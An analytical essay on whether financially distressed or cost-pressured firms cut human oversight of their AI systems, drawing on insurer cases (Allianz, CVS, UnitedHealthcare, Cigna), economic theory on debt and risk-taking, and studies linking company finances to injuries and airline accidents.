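# Financial distress at firms that deploy AI and the erosion of human oversight

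## Human oversight, financial distress and the question between them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to keep an automated system from causing harm. They test it before release, review its outputs, monitor it in use and stop it if it goes wrong. Much of this work falls to deploying firms, which are companies that use an AI system in their own operations or products, whether or not they built it. Oversight takes paid staff time and seldom brings in revenue, so it is an obvious candidate for cuts when a company needs to save money. A firm is in financial distress when it cannot pay what it owes on time, or can barely do so. It is an open question whether firms in distress, or under pressure from their share price, cut the people who check their AI. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects such as industrial accidents, product recalls and the psychology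 of supervising machines.

### Where people check an insurer's AI

In 2025, the German insurer Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet claims with no human decision, and it paid simple ones within hours. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a March 2026 account of the company's AI rules, describes the steps. A customer uploads a vet's invoice, software reads the text, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a member of staff.

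People oversee the AI at other points in the process. Before release, the company registers every planned use of AI, and staff assess its legal, privacy, data and operational risks at each stage from design to launch. After release, employees check a sample of the automated pet claims by hand, and managers monitor dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims. According to Allianz, staff can always overrule the AI, and the company can retire a system altogether.

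For some claims, a person also approves the individual decision. When a storm in Australia cuts the power and refrigerated food spoils, seven AI agents (programs that each handle one sub-task, such as checking the weather or looking for fraud) prepare the claim. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) says that a claims handler then reads a summary and makes the payout decision every time. A step where an automated process cannot continue until a person approves is a checkpoint. The March 2026 account mentions only that possible rejections go to experienced handlers. Neither account reports a change of practice, but the two rules would need very different numbers of staff.

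Allianz is far from financial distress, with a record operating profit of 14.1 billion euros for the first nine months of 2026. Its oversight arrangements, which are known only from its own description, are an example of oversight at a firm that can easily afford it.

### What each check costs, and how a firm can thin it

The law often stops a firm from abolishing a human check. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public insurance scheme for older people, requires a health professional to review any denial on medical grounds, and that some states let only a licensed clinician issue a denial. An insurer can satisfy such a rule and still spend much less on the review. The best-documented examples come from health insurance, largely because a Senate inquiry obtained more than 280,000 pages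 of records from three large insurers.

Testing a model before release takes staff time and delays its use. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a fairly careful test at the insurer CVS. The company trained a model on hospital and nursing-facility requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tried it on later requests at two settings. CVS's own staff judged that one setting wrongly approved 1.5% of requests and the other 2.1%, and CVS put the cost of the difference at more than $8 million. A firm can reduce this work by testing fewer cases, counting only one type of error, or approving the model first and examining it later. At UnitedHealthcare, a committee learned that an automated model had led to faster handling and more denials in early tests. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that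 the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to revisit some of the rules afterwards.

Having people approve individual decisions is usually the expensive part of oversight, because each case adds to the cost. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing one denial can cost a few hundred dollars, since a nurse screens the claim and a doctor then reviews it. The simplest way to save money is to employ fewer reviewers. In January 2019, CVS projected that requests for advance approval in the division covering its Medicare Advantage members would grow by 16% that year, while the clinical team reviewing them would shrink from 242 people to 220. If people had reviewed every request, reviewer load (the number of cases one reviewer must handle in a given time) would have risen by about 28%. CVS was relying on automation to handle the growth,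 though one of the planned projects did not start until August 2020.

Reviews can also get shorter. UnitedHealthcare tested a tool that points clinicians to the important evidence in a file, and it cut six to ten minutes from each review. This need not make the review worse if the clinician only spends less time searching, but it does if the clinician stops reading anything the tool has not pointed to.

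At the far end, reviewers approve by default, signing off the machine's output unless something unusual happens. Cigna, another large American insurer, used software that flagged tests the company did not accept for a given diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported that internal records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and it says the software does not use AI, according to Healthcare Dive. The case is still relevant because a person can sign off an AI's output in bulk just as easily.

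It also shows that thin review can lead an insurer to deny claims it would otherwise pay, in addition to saving wages. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to turn down about 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Cigna had been paying these claims without looking at them. A proper review could have cost more than $135, so refusing them was worthwhile only because each denial cost almost nothing.

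Sampled audits are cheaper, and a firm can shrink them almost unnoticed. Suppose an AI system wrongly handles one claim in 200, and an auditor recognises every error she sees. The chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*, which is 95% for 600 claims and 39% for 100. Cutting the sample from 600 to 100 saves five-sixths of the auditor's time and still lets the firm truthfully report regular audits, but the audit will probably miss the fault.

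Live monitoring needs someone to read the dashboard and enough staff time to investigate what it shows. A firm can reduce monitoring by checking less often or by raising the alarm threshold. The authority to stop an AI system costs little until someone uses it. The firm then faces a backlog and lost sales, and it needs staff who can still do the work by hand. If it has dismissed them, the formal authority remains, but the firm may not be able to afford to use it.

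### When losing a check is no loss

Some checks catch nothing, and dropping them makes nobody less safe. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), a consultancy's account of a survey of technology leaders, found that companies frequently put human review on routine, low-risk decisions, where it adds friction without benefit, while decisions that need judgement get limited or inconsistent scrutiny. In health insurance, for example, Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests for advance approval between 2019 and 2023. In research summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), the health-law scholar Michelle Mello and three colleagues argue that automating the clear approvals would spare patients delay and free reviewers for complex cases.

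Erosion should mean that a firm removes or weakens a check that would have caught harmful errors, not just that it employs fewer people. This is hard to observe. If reviewers overrule the machine in one case out of a thousand, the machine may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without reading the cases. Only an independent second review of the same cases, or a test with deliberately planted errors, can show which is true.

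It also matters whom a check protects. The errors CVS priced in its test were approvals its staff would have refused, so they cost CVS money. A company has good reason to keep paying for that kind of review in a bad year. Review of denials mainly protects the patient, though having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that protection. At Humana, the third insurer in the Senate inquiry, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed how expensive such hospitals are. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no documents showing that predictive software caused the rise.

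### Distress, earnings pressure and competition

People often explain cuts to oversight by saying that a company was "under financial pressure". The phrase covers at least three situations that call for different remedies.

Financial distress concerns a firm's debts, so the usual first measure is leverage, usually calculated as debt divided by total assets. A firm with $900 million of debt and $1.5 billion of assets has leverage of 0.6. That may be comfortable for a water company with steady customers but dangerous for a retailer, so researchers also use interest coverage, which is operating profit divided by the interest due. If the same firm earns $60 million and owes $50 million in interest, its coverage is 1.2, and a one-sixth fall in profit would leave nothing after interest. Another sign of distress is a breach of loan terms. Lenders commonly require a borrower to keep ratios like these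 within limits, and a breach lets them demand early repayment or, more often, renegotiate on stricter conditions. A firm can breach its loan terms while still paying every bill, but a breach has a date, and researchers can compare firms just over the limit with similar firms just inside it.

Earnings pressure is pressure on managers to reach a profit figure that investors or analysts expect, and even a firm with no debt can face it. The standard measure is the difference between a company's reported profit per share and the average of analysts' forecasts. Researchers look particularly at companies that meet the forecast exactly or beat it by a cent or two, because some of them will have done so by postponing spending. The measure is indirect, because some companies meet the forecast by luck and many steer analysts towards a number they already know they can reach.

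No such ratio measures competition on cost, which shows in prices, market shares and bids and can press on every firm in a market at once, sound or not. In April 2021, for example, a vice president at CVS told colleagues that she had until the middle of the next week to find $19.5 million of savings for the following year in the Medicare business, together with "what we have to stop doing to meet this target". One proposal was an AI system to reduce spending on nursing facilities. A colleague attributed the hurry to "their bid", apparently the offer insurers submit each June for the next year's Medicare plans. CVS was large and solvent, as were Cigna and UnitedHealthcare when they sped up their reviews. These cases show that oversight can weaken without financial distress, but not whether distress weakens it further.

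Surveys tend to blur the distinction. In HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a study made with the technology company Altimetrik, 505 senior executives named the pressures behind their adoption of AI. The most common answer was cutting operating costs, at 52%. Another 31% chose an option that combined boards, investors and competitive benchmarks, so we can't tell how many were worried about their share price and how many about a rival.

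The three pressures should produce different patterns of cuts. If distress drives the cuts, oversight should shrink around a breach of loan terms and perhaps recover once the firm has refinanced. If earnings pressure drives them, they should appear in quarters when the firm can only just meet a forecast. If competition drives them, firms in the same market should cut together, whatever their debts.

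### The chain from pressure to harm

The claim that financial pressure makes AI more dangerous combines several claims, each of which could be false. The first is that pressure leads firms to make cuts. Company accounts and records of job losses provide evidence on this, and both are plentiful, at least for publicly listed firms.

Next, the cuts have to reach oversight. They might fall on advertising or new projects instead, and a firm close to failure might even protect its checks because it could not survive an accident. Evidence on this step has to come from inside companies: internal documents, official investigations, surveys, and counts of reviewers and cases. Those counts are hard to get, and an outside researcher is unlikely to find them in an annual report. In July 2026, for example, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) had to ask UnitedHealthcare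 how many employees and contractors had evaluated requests for care after a hospital stay in each year since 2023, and how many of them were doctors.

Finally, less oversight has to lead to more harm, and whether it does depends on how many errors the reviewers were catching before. Experiments can measure that under controlled conditions, and accident investigations can sometimes trace a particular injury to a missing check. Appeals offer another clue. According to the same letter, federal data from June 2024 show that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients or their doctors appealed, so the first review let through many decisions that did not stand up. But patients appeal only a small share of denials, probably the more doubtful ones, and the figure does not show whether software, hurried reviewers or company policy was at fault.

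Statistical studies of company finances and workplace injuries or product recalls compare financial pressure with harm, without data on the people who do the checking. A firm's injuries may rise in a bad year because it dismissed inspectors or because it stopped replacing old machinery, and only the first explanation would apply directly to AI.

A direct test would follow the same AI-deploying firms over several years and compare their debts and profits with their reviewer numbers, case volumes, time per case and the rate at which reviewers overrule the AI. No published study appears to have done this. Lawmakers and journalists have looked hardest at health insurance, but even there, basic data on whether AI leads to better or worse decisions are not public, according to Stanford Health Policy.

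## Why a firm short of money might cut oversight, and why it might not

Economists have argued since the 1970s about how debt and a lack of money change the risks a company takes. Most of their arguments also apply to employing people to check an AI system, although the original papers concern loans, power stations and oil companies, and the arguments lead to different conclusions. They are easier to compare using an invented example. A company uses AI to decide customers' cases and can employ reviewers for $2 million a year. The reviewers lower the yearly chance of a disastrous error, which would cost $100 million in compensation, from 5% to 1%. This reduces the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million. The company would therefore spend $2 million to prevent $4 million in expected losses, but whether its owners want to do so depends on how much they have to lose.

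### Owners who cannot lose more than they have

Equity is what would remain for the owners if the company sold everything it had and paid its debts. If owners with $200 million of equity keep the reviewers, they pay $2 million in wages and face an expected loss of $1 million, so they can expect to end the year with $197 million. Without the reviewers, the expected loss is $5 million and they can expect to end with $195 million, so they keep the reviewers.

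If the owners have only $30 million, the $100 million error costs them just that $30 million, because limited liability means owners can lose no more than they put into a company. If they pay the reviewers, they have a 99% chance of keeping $28 million, worth $27.72 million on average. If they dismiss the reviewers, they have a 95% chance of keeping the full $30 million, worth $28.5 million on average. Dismissing the reviewers therefore leaves the owners $780,000 better off on average. It leaves people outside the company $2.78 million worse off on average, because they bear the part of the loss that the owners cannot cover, and the error is now five times as likely.

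The owners gain by dismissing the reviewers when equity is below about $49.5 million. If equity is *E* million dollars, keeping the reviewers is worth 0.99 × (*E* − 2) to the owners and dismissing them is worth 0.95 × *E*. The two are equal when 0.04 × *E* = 1.98, which gives *E* = 49.5.

The legal economist Steven Shavell proved the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). When a party must pay for any harm it causes, it takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and above that level it takes more care the more it owns. His main model treats care as effort rather than spending, which would put the threshold here at $50 million. If the firm pays for care in cash, the threshold is slightly lower, because the owners would have lost the $2 million anyway if the disaster happened.

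The threshold is about half the possible loss, so a company that could not cover the full loss may still keep its reviewers. At $60 million of equity, keeping them is worth $57.42 million to the owners, and dismissing them is worth $57 million. But the threshold does not rise with the size of the disaster. If the error would cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, the reviewers prevent $40 million of expected harm a year, yet owners with $30 million of equity still gain by dismissing them.

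The threshold also depends on how effective the review is. If the reviewers could lower the chance of disaster only to 2.5%, they would still prevent more harm than they cost, but the threshold would rise to $78 million. A company that was getting poorer would therefore cut mediocre review before it cut better review.

Courts can change the calculation by holding a company liable only if it was careless. If they accept paid reviewers as proper care, owners who keep them owe nothing after a disaster, and the threshold falls to $40 million. Shavell found more generally that a rule excusing careful parties gives a stronger incentive to take care, but that the poorest parties still ignore it. A poor company may not buy insurance either, because much of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise bear. A company with $30 million that buys $100 million of cover spends 70% of its premium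 on losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else.

None of this requires debt. A start-up with $30 million and no loans faces the same choice as a company with $500 million of assets and $470 million of debts. Financial distress matters because losses reduce equity. A company whose equity falls from $60 million to $45 million in a bad year drops below the threshold even though its AI and customers haven't changed, while one whose equity falls from $2 billion to $1 billion stays above it. Limited liability can hardly affect how an insurer the size of Allianz reviews its pet claims. It is a more plausible explanation for small firms, for firms that owe nearly as much as they own, and for AI uses where one error could do enormous damage.

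### How existing debts change the owners' choices

Risk-shifting means taking gambles whose gains go to a firm's owners and whose losses fall largely on creditors or victims. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that no one would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested only $10,000, because the entrepreneur would bet on unlikely large payoffs, keep most of the winnings and leave the lenders with most of the losses.

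The owners of an indebted company can gain from a risky project even when it is worth less on average than a safe one. Say a company owes $90 million next year and can choose between a safe project that will bring in $100 million and a risky one that will bring in either $150 million or $40 million, with equal chances. The risky project is worth $95 million on average, $5 million less than the safe one. But the owners get $10 million from the safe project and an average of $30 million from the risky one, because they keep $60 million if it succeeds and don't have to cover the shortfall if it fails. The lenders' average repayment drops from $90 million to $65 million.

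Risk-shifting is a poor explanation for dismissing reviewers, because the saving is small and certain, and $2 million will not rescue a company that cannot repay $90 million. A risk-shifting company would be more likely to put its AI to a lucrative new use before anyone had tested it properly. It might even spend more on AI while it was in trouble. Testing before release would be the check most at risk, because it delays the launch.

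Debt can also discourage owners from worthwhile spending. Myers (1976) showed in *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* that part of the benefit of such spending goes to the lenders, whose loans become safer. Owners will put money in only if the return covers both their outlay and the lenders' share. Besides factories and research, Myers counted all variable costs, including maintenance, recruitment and training, as spending that a firm can decide against.

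The effect can occur even if an AI error harms only the company's owners and lenders. Suppose a company is worth $130 million and owes $100 million, and a serious AI error would drive away customers worth $100 million. If the owners put up $2 million for reviewers, the error becomes 4 percentage points less likely. That is worth $1.2 million to the owners, who would lose their $30 million stake if the error happened, and $2.8 million to the lenders, who would lose $70 million. The total benefit is $4 million, twice what the reviewers cost, but the owners would lose $800,000 on average by paying for them.

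Myers added that the problem is worse for spending that lowers the company's risk, because more of the benefit then goes to the lenders. Spending that makes the company riskier can benefit its owners. Human oversight lowers risk almost by definition, so on this argument an indebted company should be less willing to fund it than advertising or product development with the same return.

### When cash is scarce

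A company can have valuable assets and still lack the cash to pay its staff. Its $200 million of equity may be tied up in buildings, software and customer contracts. Its owners would bear all of a $100 million loss, and spending $2 million on human reviewers would still prevent $4 million in expected losses. But the company has to pay the reviewers now, and the expected losses come next year. If a dollar now is worth more to the company than two dollars next year, it is better off cutting the reviewers.

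This is far from true for a healthy firm. At an interest rate of 10%, $4 million next year is worth about $3.6 million today, so the reviewers easily pay for themselves. It can be true for a firm with a financing constraint, meaning it cannot raise money even for spending that would pay for itself. If a company is $2 million short of an interest payment, and missing the payment would force it to sell a division for $10 million less than the division is worth, the company loses $5 for each dollar it is short.

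Cutting oversight becomes much more attractive when errors take longer to become expensive. An AI system may wrongly reject people for years before anyone sues. If the $4 million of losses came after three years instead of one, a company that requires a return of only 26% a year would prefer to cut oversight. If they came after five years, a required return of 15% would be enough, and many companies that are not in distress require that much.

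Owners with limited liability still have every reason to catch small losses, such as the wrong approvals in CVS's test, but a company that cannot meet its payroll may have to stop checking even for these. It will probably cut contract reviewers, overtime and outside audits before permanent staff, because they are quicker to stop and dismissing staff uses up cash in notice periods and redundancy pay.

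### Missed targets and threats

Companies may not make these calculations, since few know how likely their AI is to cause a disaster, with or without reviewers. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described companies that manage with rules of thumb. Managers compare results with a target, usually based on the company's own past or on similar firms. While results are good enough, they leave most things alone and tolerate some slack, meaning more staff and money than the work needs. When results fall short, they look for a remedy close to the problem, and if that fails, they turn to parts of the company that cannot easily resist.

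Cyert and March thought that activities whose contribution is hard to calculate, such as research, were especially vulnerable to cuts. Oversight is also hard to value, because the accounts show reviewers' salaries but not the disasters they prevented. The CVS vice president hurrying to find savings was searching in this way. In this theory, a missed target starts the search, whatever the firm's debt. A profitable company that has narrowly missed its target will look for cuts, while one that is losing less money than it expected may not. The theory is less clear about what the company will end up doing, because a price rise or a new product could also close the gap.

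A separate theory concerns how threat affects people's thinking. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company that was cutting staff, describe a threat as an event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. Both a bankruptcy petition and a collapse in the share price would count. The management scholar Rita McGrath uses the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose shares had fallen from around $80 to $9, as an illustration.

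Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that threatened organisations become rigid. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, people take in less information, fewer and more senior people make the decisions, and the organisation falls back on what it has learned to do best. Staw and his colleagues also expected threatened organisations to try to save money. The loss of information is the most interesting part for AI oversight. A reviewer who notices that an AI system's errors are increasing has to get someone with authority to listen. If a few senior managers now make all the decisions and read less than before, they may not act on her warning, even though her job is safe.

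Rigidity could equally protect oversight. An insurer whose nurses have always read the files may cling to that routine in a crisis and postpone the AI. The theory does not predict whether a firm will fall back on reading files or on cutting costs. Staw and his colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, not on new data, and later work has not made up for this. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of that work and concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's core arguments and still needed to clarify which kinds of threat make organisations rigid. The theory is the weakest basis in this section for a prediction about AI.

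### Why trouble might make a firm more careful

Ten years after his paper with Meckling, Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers tend to waste cash when their companies earn more than they can invest well, and that debt limits this waste. His main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, and the companies used the money to keep exploring even when the returns did not cover the cost of capital. They also bought retailers and office equipment makers, mostly with poor results. Debt, he argued, forces managers to pay out the spare cash, because lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it does not pay.

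On this view, a financially comfortable company is the one to worry about. It can afford an AI project that nobody has thought through, as well as human review of routine decisions, which PwC found achieves little. A manager with interest to pay has good reason to drop both, but should keep reviewers who save the company twice what they cost.

Jensen expected debt to help mainly at companies with large cash flows and few good ways to invest them, and he accepted that its costs rise as a company borrows more. Debt also disciplines managers for the benefit of owners, not outsiders. If an AI system's errors harm patients who rarely appeal, an efficient manager may see the review of denials as waste. Jensen's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that moderate debt harms oversight, but a much weaker reason to trust that oversight will hold up at a company close to default.

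Lenders have their own reason to protect oversight. In the example based on Myers, they gain $2.8 million from reviewers who cost $2 million. If they reduced the company's interest bill by $1 million in return for a promise to keep the reviewers, both sides would gain. Myers recognised that lenders and owners could make such deals but thought them costly. The two sides tend to distrust each other when a company is in trouble, and lenders cannot rely on what managers say about the value of the spending.

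A loan contract cannot easily prevent cuts to oversight in advance either. Jensen and Meckling thought that terms protecting lenders completely would have to cover most of what a company does, until the lenders were practically running it. Myers observed that no sensible lawyer would draft a clause requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions". Lenders can demand audited accounts and limit dividends. Limiting dividends keeps money in the company that might pay for reviewers, but it doesn't help once the money has run out. Short-term loans work better because the lender can ask questions at each renewal. But even an attentive lender is protecting its own money, and one with a first claim on the company's buildings may not care much what happens to the company's customers.

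Owners can lose expected future profits as well as the equity in the accounts. Suppose the company with $30 million of equity also expects future profits worth $40 million, which would disappear if it failed. The owners now have $70 million at stake. Keeping the reviewers is worth $67.32 million and dismissing them $66.5 million, so the owners keep them. The reasoning about limited liability therefore implies that, of two companies with identical accounts, a good business with a temporary problem is more likely to keep its checks than one with poor prospects. But distress usually comes with worsening prospects, so expected future profits shrink along with the equity, and the incentive to keep the reviewers weakens.

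Fragility can even make a weak company more careful than a strong one. If the possible loss were $20 million instead of $100 million, with the reviewers' cost and the probabilities unchanged, the owners with $200 million would have to spend $2 million on reviewers to save an expected $800,000, so they would do without them. For the weak company, a $20 million loss might breach its loan terms and destroy the business, including its future profits. It would then lose $70 million, so reviewers would save it an expected $2.8 million, more than they cost. The weak company therefore takes more care than the strong one over errors just large enough to ruin it, but less over errors far larger than anything it could pay. Someone who studied only small and medium-sized accidents could find that distressed firms are safer and wrongly conclude that the same is true of disasters.

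Jensen and Meckling noted that managers may avoid steps that make bankruptcy more likely, even when those steps would benefit the owners, if they would lose a well-paid job or if their skills are useful mainly to their present company. Such a manager would keep the reviewers even when owners with $30 million would cut them. But a manager who expects to lose the job at the end of the quarter unless costs come down has little reason to care about a 5% chance of disaster.

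### Pressure that needs no distress

Rich companies can also have good reason to cut oversight. The owners with $200 million keep their reviewers because they expect to pay for the harm. If the people harmed recovered less than half of their losses, perhaps because most never learned that an AI had made a mistake, those owners would also save money by dismissing the reviewers. Recent economic models of AI suggest further reasons unrelated to a company's debts.

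One reason a firm short of money might cut oversight is that AI makes review look expensive. Suppose handling a case costs $10 in staff time and checking it costs $2. If AI handles the case for 10 cents, the check goes from 17% of the total cost to 95%, leaving almost nothing else to cut. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy on this imbalance. The cost of automating work falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. In the model, only AI output that people can verify adds to useful production. If a firm doubles its AI's output but can verify only half as large a share, its useful production stays the same and it has more unchecked work.

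Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI unchecked on tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive for people to check, because each firm keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others. They call this "privately rational", and the incentive applies to healthy firms as well as failing ones. They think having a second AI do the checking does not solve the problem, because the two systems are likely to share blind spots.

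Under this model, a temporary cut could also have lasting effects. Catalini and colleagues measure a firm's ability to verify as experience multiplied by hours. A beginner with a quarter of an experienced reviewer's experience would need four times as long to do the same review, and people gain that experience largely by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. A company that dismisses its best reviewers in a bad year may therefore be unable to restore the quality of its reviews when it recovers. On the other hand, Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become a competitive advantage because customers will pay for results they can trust. A company that sells verified work would make its product worse by cutting reviewers, though it is unclear how often customers can tell whether work has been properly verified.

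Human oversight can also weaken while the number of reviewers stays the same. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Susan Athey and others in which workers put less effort into learning about a case when the AI usually makes the decision. If a reviewer's opinion settles only one case in ten, nine-tenths of her effort in forming opinions is wasted. So even when the AI predicts better than people do, a firm may do better to leave decisions to them, or to hold back on making the AI more reliable. This result is theoretical and does not measure how closely real reviewers read their files.

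Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that paying people to oversee an AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. If a firm rewards reviewers for the errors they find, and a careful check takes $1 worth of effort, the reward must be at least $100 per error when one case in 100 is wrong and $10,000 when one in 10,000 is. A firm short of money would presumably give up on oversight sooner, but a rich one might also decide that catching the remaining errors is not worth the price.

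Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite Bastani and Cachon's result in the literature review of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper about competition. They ask why firms would replace so many workers with AI that they damage their own sales. Their example proportions and a wage of $100 per task illustrate the answer. AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If there are ten equal firms, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of that.

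Each firm therefore automates too much. If the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each of the ten firms automates 66.5% of its tasks, though their joint profit would be highest at 35%. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as they would jointly choose. A monopolist does not automate too much, because it bears the entire loss of sales. Every firm in the model can foresee the lost sales, but automating is still its best move whatever the others do, so an agreement to automate less would not last.

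The harm in this model comes from lost customers, not from unchecked errors, and the baseline assumes that AI does each task exactly as well as a person. Under these assumptions, sound, profitable firms can be drawn into cuts that they all regret. The argument would apply directly to oversight if one firm's AI disaster damaged trust in the whole industry, since each firm would then bear only part of the harm from its own carelessness. It would not apply if customers blamed only the firm responsible, or if no one noticed the error.

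### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these arguments predict that firms with more debt will have less oversight. They differ on which other firms would cut oversight and on which checks firms would drop first.

| Explanation | Firms most likely to cut | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Those worth little compared with the harm they could do, with or without debt | Checks against disasters go, while checks against small losses stay |
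| Risk-shifting | Those close to default that still have a chance of a large win | Untested launches increase, and spending on AI may rise |
| Underinvestment | Those whose lenders would gain most from safer operations | Oversight recovers when lenders write off part of the debt |
| Scarce cash | Those unable to borrow, even if they own a lot | Checks that protect the firm's own money go too |
| Missed targets | Those just below target, including profitable ones | Cuts follow the gap to the target, not the level of debt |
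| Rigidity under threat | Those facing a sudden crisis | Reviewers stay, but their warnings no longer change decisions |
| Costly verification | Any firm whose AI has become cheap or reliable | Review per case falls at rich and poor firms alike |
| Competition | Those with many rivals | Monopolists cut less than firms in crowded markets |

If fragility makes firms careful, the pattern should reverse for losses of moderate size, and weak companies should check more than strong ones.

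Statistical studies of accidents, injuries and recalls can test only some of this. A finding that indebted firms have more accidents would fit limited liability, risk-shifting and underinvestment equally well. How a firm responds to an unexpected payment is more informative. If a company with $30 million of equity receives a $3 million windfall, its equity is still far below the $49.5 million at which employing reviewers would be in its owners' own interest. If it spends more on safety even so, a shortage of cash had probably held that spending back.

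## What company finances predict about accidents, injuries and recalls

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave many US companies a windfall by temporarily letting them bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. They brought home $312 billion. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared injuries at these companies' US workplaces before and after the change with injuries at similar workplaces whose owners had made no profit abroad. Relative to the comparison group, the injury rate fell by about 2.4%, and it fell further at companies with more debt.

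The effect is small. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had 353 employees and about 15 recorded injuries a year, so a 2.4% fall in injuries prevents roughly one every three years. But the windfall was small too, at most about 4% of the average company's assets. The result suggests that a shortage of cash had been holding back spending on safety. Limited liability cannot explain much of the effect, because by their very rough estimate an injury costs the company about $99,000, far less than most listed companies could pay.

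### Debt and injuries at the same workplace

Windfalls are rare, so most studies compare firms that already differ in their debts or profits, and such firms usually differ in other ways too. Heavy machinery, for example, injures people but is also good security for a loan, so companies that own a lot of it may have both more debt and more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared injuries at the same workplace in years when its owner had more or less debt, and adjusted for changes that affected a whole industry or state. Their injury counts came from a US government survey for 2002 to 2009, and the comparison covers 7,918 workplaces that took part more than once.

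When a company's leverage was one standard deviation higher (about 22 cents more debt per dollar of assets), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% more common. In industries with a lot of plant and equipment, total injuries were 7.7% higher. These effects are modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much injuries change after an inspection that ends in a fine or after a plant unionises.

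Injuries correlated with the company's debt from one and two years earlier, but not with its debt in the years that followed. This makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

Companies with more cash and higher cash flow had fewer injuries, but both links disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. One possible reason is that busy years bring in more money but also more accidents. Spending on safety also uses up cash, which would hide some of the benefit of having more cash. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events, including the tax holiday, that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

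| Event | Workplaces compared | Estimated effect of one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Owners with and without foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash | Multinationals may differ from domestic companies in unseen ways |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Owners with a lot of debt falling due and owners with little | 11.9% more injuries with less cash | Injury trends in the two groups already differed |
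| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers and similar workplaces of other firms | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash | Only 19 oil companies |

The percentages in the table are scaled up to a change of one standard deviation in cash flow. The tax windfall was only about 28% of that, so a measured fall of 2.4% becomes 8.7%. The measured effects are also fragile. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax holiday's effect stayed about the same size, but under one of their two statistical methods it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Their best argument is that a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the other two, so the events can count as three separate tests. Some hidden difference between firms might explain one result, but hidden differences would push all three in the same direction only by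 coincidence.

It is harder to tell which kinds of safety spending the companies cut. Safety spending includes new machines and replacement parts, as well as training, supervision and audits of whether staff follow the rules. Only the training, supervision and audits resemble human oversight of AI, and companies do not generally track what they spend on either kind.

### Airlines and product recalls

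Airlines are easier to study than most businesses because US law requires even privately held ones to disclose their finances, and federal investigators record every accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. If an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At early-1980s accident rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

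The margin of error on the main estimate just includes zero by the usual standard. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That counts against the explanation that some airlines have good managers who both make money and avoid accidents.

The link between profit and accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, and profit had no clear effect at the largest ones. Rose suggests that the largest carriers may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. The differences between the groups could also be due to chance, since the average airline had little more than one accident a year.

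Rose therefore turned to incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and are almost 30 times as common. Between 1981 and 1986, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents. Profitable large airlines may have been less safe, or they may have reported incidents more honestly. Airlines certainly did not report everything. International flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as Rose would have expected on similar domestic flights, even though accidents were more common on them.

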